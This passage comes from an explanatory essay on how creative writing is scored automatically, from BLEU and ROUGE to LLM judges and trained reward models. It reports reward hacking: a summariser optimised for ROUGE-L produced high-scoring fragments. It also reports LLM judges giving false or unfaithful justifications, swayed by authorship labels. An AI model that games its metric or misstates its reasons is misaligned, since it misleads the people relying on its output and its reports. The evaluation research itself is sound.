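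These scores suggest that BLEU did no obvious harm, but they don't show that it rewarded anything creative. The original 7-billion-parameter model scored 51.3 on the same tasks, and its output was sometimes unrelated to the request, such as program code in response to a prompt for headlines. Some of the improvement may simply come from doing what the prompt asked. The human comparison has no separate result for creative tasks.

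### What happens when a system optimises ROUGE?

Training on a surface score can also make the writing much worse. *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (Paulus, Xiong and Socher, 2017) compares three versions of a program that summarises news articles. One was trained only to predict human summaries word by word, one was rewarded for its ROUGE-L score, and one was trained with both methods. Five crowdworkers rated each version's summaries of 100 articles on a scale of 1 to 10.

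| Training | ROUGE-1 | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word prediction | 38.30 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 41.16 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 39.87 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The version trained only on ROUGE-L had the highest ROUGE-1 score and the lowest ratings. Its summary of an article about the racing driver Jenson Button starts normally and then breaks into "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races. . The race." That summary scored 50.00 on ROUGE-1, while a more readable one from the word-prediction version scored 41.58. Fragments like these can match words in the reference, and ROUGE has no penalty for an unfinished sentence. Training on word prediction discourages such fragments because they are improbable in human summaries, which is presumably why the combined version reads better.

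Later experiments found related problems. In *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (2019), a program trained on ROUGE-L produced six summaries with redundant sentences, while one trained on a learned reward produced two and received significantly higher human ratings. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes a simpler way to optimise a score, by generating many summaries and keeping the one that scores highest. Quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level when the researchers selected by ROUGE than when they selected by a reward model.

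The same study found that ROUGE becomes less informative as the writing improves. Its scores matched human raters' judgments about 57% of the time on summaries by models trained on human examples, but only about 50% of the time, no better than chance, on summaries by a stronger model trained on human preferences.

Chang and colleagues avoided a collapse like the one in 2017, which they credit to stronger starting models, better references and better training algorithms. A modern model already writes complete sentences, so brief training on BLEU is less likely to break them. The risk is probably greater in fiction. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) warns that reinforcement learning on stories often exploits superficial patterns instead of developing creative ability.

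### Which uses are defensible?

Developers can compare models by their perplexity on novels newer than the models' training data, giving every model the same amount of preceding text. The scores should be converted to bits per character because models divide text into tokens differently. They show how well a model has learned the patterns of published fiction, but not how well it writes. Gurung and Lapata chose the version of their fine-tuned model that best predicted the validation chapters, yet readers strongly preferred every alternative to it, probably because it had overfitted to a small number of books.

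**Catching repetition.** Counting repeated n-grams is a quick way to find stories that are stuck in a loop, though a low count shows only that a story lacks this one common defect. In the fine-tuned model's chapters, only 23.7% of the words were distinct, compared with 32.7% before fine-tuning. Some developers build such counts into training. *POLARIS* (2026), for example, combines an LLM judge's rating of a story with penalties for repetition and unsuitable length. But repetition may be deliberate. Paulus and colleagues stopped their program from using any three-word sequence twice, which suits news summaries because those written by humans almost never repeat one. The same rule would have prevented Frost from repeating his last line.

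N-gram overlap is well suited to finding copied text if a high score is treated as a warning. Gurung and Lapata measured the share of three-word sequences in each plan that did not appear in the story material. For the 7-billion-parameter model, training lowered that share from 60.7% to 29.8%, so the trained plans reused much more of the material's wording. The share for the finished chapters stayed at about 77%. A similar check against a collection of published novels could find borrowed passages, but only from those novels. Low overlap doesn't establish originality, since a program can take another writer's plot and characters without reusing the wording.

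A developer can check for regressions by running each new version of a program on the same prompts with the same settings and looking for sudden changes in perplexity, length, repetition or common phrases. This can reveal a habit that an overall quality score hides. After training with BLEU, for instance, Chang and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model began 27.1% of its answers with "Certainly!", although fewer than 1% of the reference answers contained the word. A sudden change shows the developer which outputs to read, but not whether they have become worse. Stories can also become duller while all these numbers stay the same.

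## Do newer automatic judges recognise literary quality any better?

Newer automatic judges match readers' judgements better than BLEU and ROUGE do. But much of what they detect is clumsy or machine-written prose, and they are far less reliable when comparing two competent texts. Each method also fixes one fault of the older scores but keeps another.

### Comparing meanings instead of words

Researchers introduced BERTScore in 2019 to deal with BLEU's blindness to paraphrase. A language model turns each word into a vector, a list of numbers that depends on the surrounding sentence as well as on the word itself. Words with similar uses get vectors that point in similar directions, so the cosine of the angle between two vectors can serve as a measure of similarity. The program then looks for the closest partner of every word:

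precision = average, over the output's words, of the highest similarity to any reference word

recall = average, over the reference's words, of the highest similarity to any output word

BERTScore = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

BLEU gave "The son pardoned the parent who had deserted him" a score of zero against the reference "The boy forgave the father who had left him". BERTScore should rate that sentence highly, because "pardoned" is close to "forgave" and "parent" to "father". But "He laid a second plate for the old deserter" contains no word for forgiveness, and would probably still score below the version in which the father forgives the boy, which uses the same words as the reference. BERTScore therefore handles paraphrase but not the one-to-many problem, since a good story with a different plot still doesn't match the reference's meaning.

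Other learned metrics work without a reference. UNION, which had the highest correlations in the OpenMEVA results above, learned to distinguish human-written stories from copies that its developers had deliberately damaged. It is therefore good at finding damage, but that is only part of judging a story. A metric can also be trained directly on readers' ratings, but its scores then reflect those readers' taste and the instructions they were given. A metric trained on HANNA's ratings, for example, would probably mark down "Hills Like White Elephants" for its simple setting and small cast.

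### Is new wording creative wording?

The Creativity Index, which credits wording not found in a large collection of web text, needs no reference story, and a new metaphor can raise the score. For a minimum length L, the program finds every run of at least L words that the story shares with the collection. It then calculates the share of the story's words outside those runs:

U(L) = words outside every shared run of L or more words / all words

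Creativity Index = average of U(L) over a chosen range of L

Suppose a 20-word passage contains a five-word run and a separate seven-word run that also occur on the web. At L = 5 both runs count, which leaves 8 of the 20 words unmatched, so U is 0.40. At L = 6 and L = 7 only the longer run counts, and U is 0.65. At L = 8 or more nothing matches, and U is 1. The passage's index is 0.57 if L runs from 5 to 7, but 0.81 if it runs from 5 to 11.

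*Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found the same sensitivity in real texts. It compared 150 film plots by people, labelled creative, with 150 by language models, labelled uncreative. With L from 5 to 7, the human plots averaged 0.72 and the machine plots 0.53. With L from 5 to 11, the averages were 0.87 and 0.78, and with a different web collection they were 0.92 and 0.87. The human plots scored higher each time, but an index of 0.8 means little without knowing the range of L and the web collection used. The study also excluded well-known films, which probably raised the human scores.

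On the same plots, perplexity gave the opposite result. The machine plots averaged 7.36 and the human plots 7.03, so treating high perplexity as a sign of creativity would favour the machine plots. Lu and colleagues count this as a contradiction between the measures, but the difference is less than a tenth of a standard deviation, so perplexity did not separate the two groups.

The Creativity Index separated human from machine writing by wording, not by ideas. When Lu and colleagues applied it to solutions to practical problems, unconventional solutions averaged 0.76 and conventional ones 0.75. A story told in plain language would presumably score no higher for having an original plot. They also tried to measure ideas directly, by having a language model extract five core concepts from each text and averaging the distances between the concepts' vectors. The averages were 0.447 for 30 human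 plots and 0.421 for 30 machine plots, and this gap was much smaller than the spread among the machine plots.

*Death of the Novel(ty)* compares unusual wording with the judgment of 26 professional writers. They read passages of about 400 words, half from fiction in *The New Yorker* and half generated, mostly by OLMo and OLMo-2, two language models with public training data. A highlighted expression counted as creative only if the writers judged that it made sense on its own, fitted its context and was novel. The researchers measured the novelty of each expression's n-grams (word sequences) with a kind of perplexity based on how often those sequences occur in the models' training data, not with the Creativity Index.

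The writers were more likely to find unusual wording creative, with an increase of one standard deviation in the novelty measure roughly doubling the odds. They saw no creativity in about 91% of the most unusual expressions, but creative expressions are rare in any prose, and the writers called only about 7% of all the highlighted expressions novel.

A more serious problem is that the measure missed some creative expressions. A quarter of them had below-average novelty. One was "Even when you're here, you're not here", which a writer praised for conveying the narrator's emotional disconnection. Its word sequences are all common, and its effect depends on the story around it. By contrast, GPT-5 described a character saying his blessings "in a whisper that embarrassed the chairs", which is new but did not fit the passage.

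In the OLMo models' passages, more unusual expressions were less likely to fit their context, but the human passages showed no such relation. Rewarding a program for unusual n-grams would therefore risk producing more expressions that don't fit, much as rewarding ROUGE-L produced more fragments.

### Can a language model find the good phrases?

An LLM judge needs neither a reference nor a web collection, and it can use the context that n-gram counts ignore. *Death of the Novel(ty)* tested how well five such judges (GPT-5, Claude 4.1 and 4.5, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3 Pro) could find the expressions that the writers had marked. The F1 score combines the share of a judge's choices that the writers had also marked with the share of the writers' choices that the judge found. A perfect score would be 100, but no judge could reach it because the writers often disagreed with each other.

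With a few examples in its instructions, GPT-5 scored 41.3 at identifying novel expressions, compared with 9.6 for random choices. It scored only 13.5 at identifying expressions that did not fit their context, compared with 2.3 for random choices. The other judges had similar results. The judges were therefore much better at identifying unusual expressions than ones that did not fit, and a reader needs both abilities to tell an inventive metaphor from a mistake.

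The paper also tested how well GPT-5 and the Creativity Index predict expert writers' choices between imitations of famous authors. Both the index and the number of novel expressions GPT-5 found in a passage predicted those choices. Adding GPT-5's counts to the index improved the prediction only marginally (p = 0.096). The abstract's claim that GPT-5's ratings fit the experts' preferences better than the index does is true, but the lead is small.

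### How well do LLM judges rate whole stories?

Lu and colleagues report that LLM judges performed close to chance on creative writing. Their best judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, rated film plots from 1 to 5 for background, logic, development and originality. When the researchers counted a plot as creative only if it got at least 4 for both logic and originality, the judge's accuracy was 51%.

That figure mostly reflects the strict cut-off. Only three of the 300 plots passed, all of them human, so the other 147 human plots counted as errors. Claude's scores averaged 2.69 for the human plots and 2.02 for the machine plots, with standard deviations of 0.76 and 0.55. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a random human plot would outscore a random machine plot about 76% of the time. Claude could therefore rank human plots above machine plots fairly well, although it rarely gave high marks.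 We can't tell from these scores whether it was recognising creativity or just human authorship, because the labels depended only on who had written the plot.

The judges' inconsistency is harder to explain away. Lu and colleagues found only 40% consistency when the same judge evaluated the same item three times. On the practical problems, about 20% of verdicts contradicted each other when judges were asked whether a solution was "unconventional" instead of "conventional".

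Longer fiction with detailed human ratings provides a better test. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) collected 500 stories for *Towards A “Novel” Benchmark*, half in English and half in Chinese. The English ones ran from 3,000 to 12,000 words. Some were by prize-winning authors and some by ordinary web authors. GPT-4o and LongWriter, a model built for long texts, wrote others, and GPT-4o also rewrote human stories from outlines.

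With the help of experts, the researchers chose ten criteria:

- narrative complexity, creativity and emotional resonance
- plot, character and setting
- grammar, fluency and variety of language
- overall quality

Eight annotators from a university arts faculty, all experienced readers of literature, rated the stories from 1 to 5 without knowing who had written them. Two annotators rated each story, and they agreed well (about 0.74, where 1 is perfect). For overall quality, the English prize winners averaged 4.60, the web authors 4.08, GPT-4o's rewritten stories 3.65 and its own stories 2.91. Grammar scores differed little between the groups, but for variety of language the prize winners scored 4.46 and GPT-4o's own stories 2.78.

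Wang and colleagues then had ten models rate the same stories. They correlated the models' ratings with the annotators' separately for human, machine and rewritten stories before averaging, so a judge could not do well just by rating human stories above machine ones. The second version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best on overall quality, with correlations of 0.47 in English and 0.48 in Chinese. DeepSeek-V3 reached 0.42 in both languages, while GPT-4o reached only 0.27 and 0.26. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, reached 0.08.

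A correlation of 0.47 accounts for about 22% of the variation in the ratings. This is far above BLEU's near-zero correlation in OpenMEVA, though the stories and raters were different, but it is still too low for an editor to rely on when choosing between two manuscripts.

More detailed instructions did not always help. The judges at first had to identify specific merits and faults in plot, character and setting before scoring them. When Wang and colleagues dropped that step, Claude's average correlation rose from 0.31 to 0.45. GPT-4o also overrated machine stories, especially its own. The annotators found that the machine stories' good passages were mostly in the first 40% to 60% of the text, so a judge that reads only the opening would miss the decline.

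Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *CLIN*, tested seven more recent judges, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on 200 short Persian literary texts, many of them a single sentence. On average, the judges' scores correlated with those of five human annotators at about 0.40 for originality but only 0.07 for attractiveness. For emotion, the correlation was 0.20 on human texts and 0.09 on machine texts. Giving the judges examples with scores, taking a vote among several of them and having them debate did not consistently improve the results.

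Simple measures of vocabulary and topic matched or beat the best judge at assessing originality, variety of ideas and elaboration. These texts are too short to show much about stories, but the pattern is plausible because LLM judges do best on qualities that a rubric can define, and counting words can also measure some of those qualities.

*WebNovelBench* (Lin, Zheng and Wang, 2026) used DeepSeek-V3 to rank language models' writing against 4,000 popular Chinese web novels. As a check, DeepSeek-V3 also scored 25 winners of the Mao Dun Literature Prize, and these came out high. But when language models wrote chapters from synopses of the web novels, it placed Qwen3-235B at the 99.9th percentile, Claude 3.7 Sonnet at the 98.7th and GPT-4o at the 69th.

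Wang and colleagues' human annotators, however, gave GPT-4o's Chinese stories from human outlines an average of 3.19 for overall quality, compared with 4.03 for web authors. This doesn't directly contradict Lin and colleagues' result, because the stories and tasks differ, but Lin and colleagues' criteria probably favoured the models. One criterion partly rewards the number of literary devices, and another the frequency of sensory descriptions. The models' writing instructions included all eight criteria, so the models could tailor their stories to what the judge would score.

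### What happens when the judge knows who wrote the text?

Haverals and Martin (2026), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, tested how much an author's name affects a verdict. Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* (1947) tells the same trivial anecdote about a bus passenger in 99 styles. The researchers took 30 of these versions from Barbara Wright's English translation and had GPT-4 write its own for each style. Then 556 people and 13 language models chose the version that better matched the named style. Some saw no labels, some saw the correct authors, and some saw the labels swapped. The table shows how often they chose GPT-4's version.

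| Labels | People | LLM judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

Swapping the correct labels shifted people's choices by 13.7 percentage points and the models' choices by 34.3. All 13 models were affected more than people were, Llama 4 Maverick the least and GPT-3.5 Turbo the most. In a second experiment, 14 models judged one another's versions against Queneau's, and the labels shifted their choices by 25.8 points.

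One exercise bans the letter "e", so anyone can check whether a version follows the rule. Wright's version never breaks it, but GPT-4's breaks it nine times. The LLM judges chose GPT-4's version 28.9% of the time when it was labelled correctly and 63.9% of the time when the label credited a human. People chose it less often when the label credited a human, with their rate falling from 38.7% to 18.2%. GPT-4o Mini justified its choice by claiming that the text had avoided the letter.

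Haverals and Martin also compared 5,846 pairs of explanations. In each pair, the same judge discussed the same two texts, once with correct labels and once with swapped labels. The judge changed its choice in 32.5% of the pairs. When both explanations appealed to a formal rule, the judge moved that argument to the other text about 30% of the time, compared with only 9% for arguments about clarity.

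The participants were matching styles, not rating quality, so the size of the effect may not carry over to ordinary stories. The bias differs from the one in Tutone and colleagues' study, where an LLM judge that saw no labels gave higher marks to AI stories. A judge may therefore favour human prose when a label names the author and machine prose when the author is hidden, so removing the labels deals with only the first bias.

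### Which features change a judge's score?

An automatic judge may recognise the author of famous prose even without a label. In *What is Good?* (Moëll, 2026), the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 rated 30 texts, from Nobel laureates' novels to anonymous forum posts. In its written reasoning, the model named the author or work for four of the five literary passages. Recognition may have raised their scores, but the study could not separate this effect from that of better writing.

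Moëll then took five passages by Toni Morrison, Gabriel García Márquez, Virginia Woolf, F. Scott Fitzgerald and George Orwell, and damaged them in one respect at a time. R1 rated each version on a ten-point scale. Moëll repeated the experiment five times with R1 and ran it once with a second reasoning model, Qwen QwQ. The table gives the average number of points lost.

| Change to the passage | DeepSeek R1 | Qwen QwQ |
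|---|---|---|
| Simpler vocabulary | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Imagery removed | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Uniform short sentences | 1.99 | 1.20 |
| Generic voice | 2.34 | 4.50 |
| Simpler sentence structure | 2.78 | 3.20 |
| All of these | 5.64 | 3.80 |

The judges' weaknesses are almost the reverse of BLEU's, which penalises any change of word too heavily. Morrison's *Beloved* opens "124 was spiteful. Full of a baby's venom." The version with simpler vocabulary replaces "spiteful" with "mean" and "venom" with "anger". With the original as the reference, these two changes alone would cut BLEU from 1 to about 0.41. R1 took an average of only half a point off the Morrison passage, which may be too little for a change that many readers would consider serious.

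The small penalty for removing imagery is more worrying in a judge of literature. R1 lowered a passage's score only slightly more when it lost its metaphors and sensory details than when it lost its less common words. R1 often praised precise vocabulary in its reasoning, but simplifying the vocabulary barely affected the scores. Its explanations are therefore poor evidence of what determined a score, as were those of the judges who changed their arguments when the labels changed.

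The results behind these averages differed widely between authors. A generic voice lowered the score of Woolf's passage by 5.7 points and Orwell's by 0.4, which fits the importance of a character's voice in Woolf's prose. No human readers rated the damaged versions, so the experiment cannot show whether R1 underestimates the importance of vocabulary and imagery. R1 may also have recognised a famous passage despite a few changed words, which would make those changes look less important.

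### Do models trained on writers' judgments do better?

A developer can also train a judge on the decisions of professional writers. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, used 1,282 machine-written paragraphs that experts had edited to remove clichés, needless explanation and other faults. They assumed that each edited version was better than its original, and they had quality scores for both. They trained several reward models on 1,000 of these pairs, and the best was a fairly small model based on ModernBERT, which encodes text but does not generate it.

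It was tested on 4,729 human preferences from five collections. The table shows how often each judge chose the same text as the human raters. Guessing would match them 50% of the time.

| Texts compared | Reward model | o3 | o1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human and AI (Synthetic Mirror) | 99.8% | 67.7% | 25.8% | 7.5% |
| Long stories, AI with AI or human (Art or Artifice) | 80.6% | 85.4% | 67.4% | 56.2% |
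| AI drafts and expert edits (LAMP) | 72.6% | 41.4% | 39.8% | 37.8% |
| Human and human (Style Mimic) | 67.3% | 67.5% | 68.7% | 47.7% |
| AI and AI, rated by the public (LM Arena) | 51.0% | 59.6% | 56.7% | 55.4% |
| Average | 74.3% | 64.3% | 51.7% | 40.9% |

The reward model's ten-point lead over o3 comes largely from the first row. Without Synthetic Mirror, the reward model averages 67.9% and o3 averages 63.5%. Pangram, which detects AI text and does not assess quality, scored 100% on Synthetic Mirror and 65.0% overall, slightly more than o3. On Style Mimic, where humans wrote both passages, Pangram fell to 47.3%, and the reward model did no better than o3 or o1. Training on expert edits helped the reward model recognise the faults of AI prose, but gave it no advantage in choosing between two human writers.

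Other evidence suggests that the reward model does more than detect AI text. *Death of the Novel(ty)* reports that passages that such models scored higher contained more expressions that the 26 writers considered creative, and more that fitted their context. Pangram's scores had no significant relation to either.

Chakrabarty and colleagues also tested the reward model on new text. They generated 20 edited versions of each of 100 machine drafts of fiction, non-fiction and marketing copy, then used the reward model to pick the best version of each. Nine professional writers ranked that version against a randomly chosen edit and the original draft. The selected version had an average rank of 1.58, compared with 2.09 for the random edit and 2.26 for the draft. The writers agreed with the reward model 66% of the time. An individual writer agreed 80% of the time when two scores differed by more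 than three points, but only 55% of the time, little better than chance, when they differed by half a point or less. The score is therefore useful mainly for picking out large differences.

Assumptions about prestige can easily enter such a score, as happened in a later version of the model. Chakrabarty and colleagues added 100 paragraphs by five award-winning authors to the training data, each with a score of 10, and 80 published paragraphs by students on writing courses, each with 7.5. The new model gave award-winning authors a median of 8.9 and language models between 4.8 and 6.6 when the writing prompts were short. It generalised to authors outside the five, but the researchers had decided in advance that award-winning authors deserved the top mark.

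### Whose taste does a trained judge learn?

In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) trained judges on popular taste instead. They collected 43,827 pairs of stories from Reddit's WritingPrompts forum and treated the story with more votes as the better one. They balanced the pairs by length, because the more popular story was otherwise longer 65% of the time. They used only pairs in which the more popular story was posted later, so that extra time to collect votes could not explain its lead.

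Their best model gives every story a score and converts the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(readers prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Training adjusts the model's scores until stories that won more votes tend to score higher. A one-point lead means a 73% probability that readers prefer the higher-scoring story. On 2,480 new pairs, the model chose the more popular story 78% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best judge without this training, did so 73% of the time, GPT-4.1 70% and Llama-3.1-8B 58%. One type of trained judge fell to 72% when it wrote out its reasoning first, much as listing faults had hurt the judges in Wang and colleagues' study.

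The advantage shrank on machine-written stories. Fein and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, then used their model to pick the best and worst of each set. Readers preferred the story it ranked best 57% of the time and the one it ranked worst 41% of the time, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance. The best and worst of 64 stories should be easy to tell apart, unless the stories were all very similar.

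The researchers read 50 of the forum pairs and found that the winners often had a surprising twist or a good joke, while many losers felt dry or confusing. A model trained on these votes will probably favour twists and jokes too. By contrast, Chakrabarty and colleagues' expert-trained reward model did no better than chance at predicting the public's preferences in LM Arena, although it agreed with professional writers on most of the other collections.
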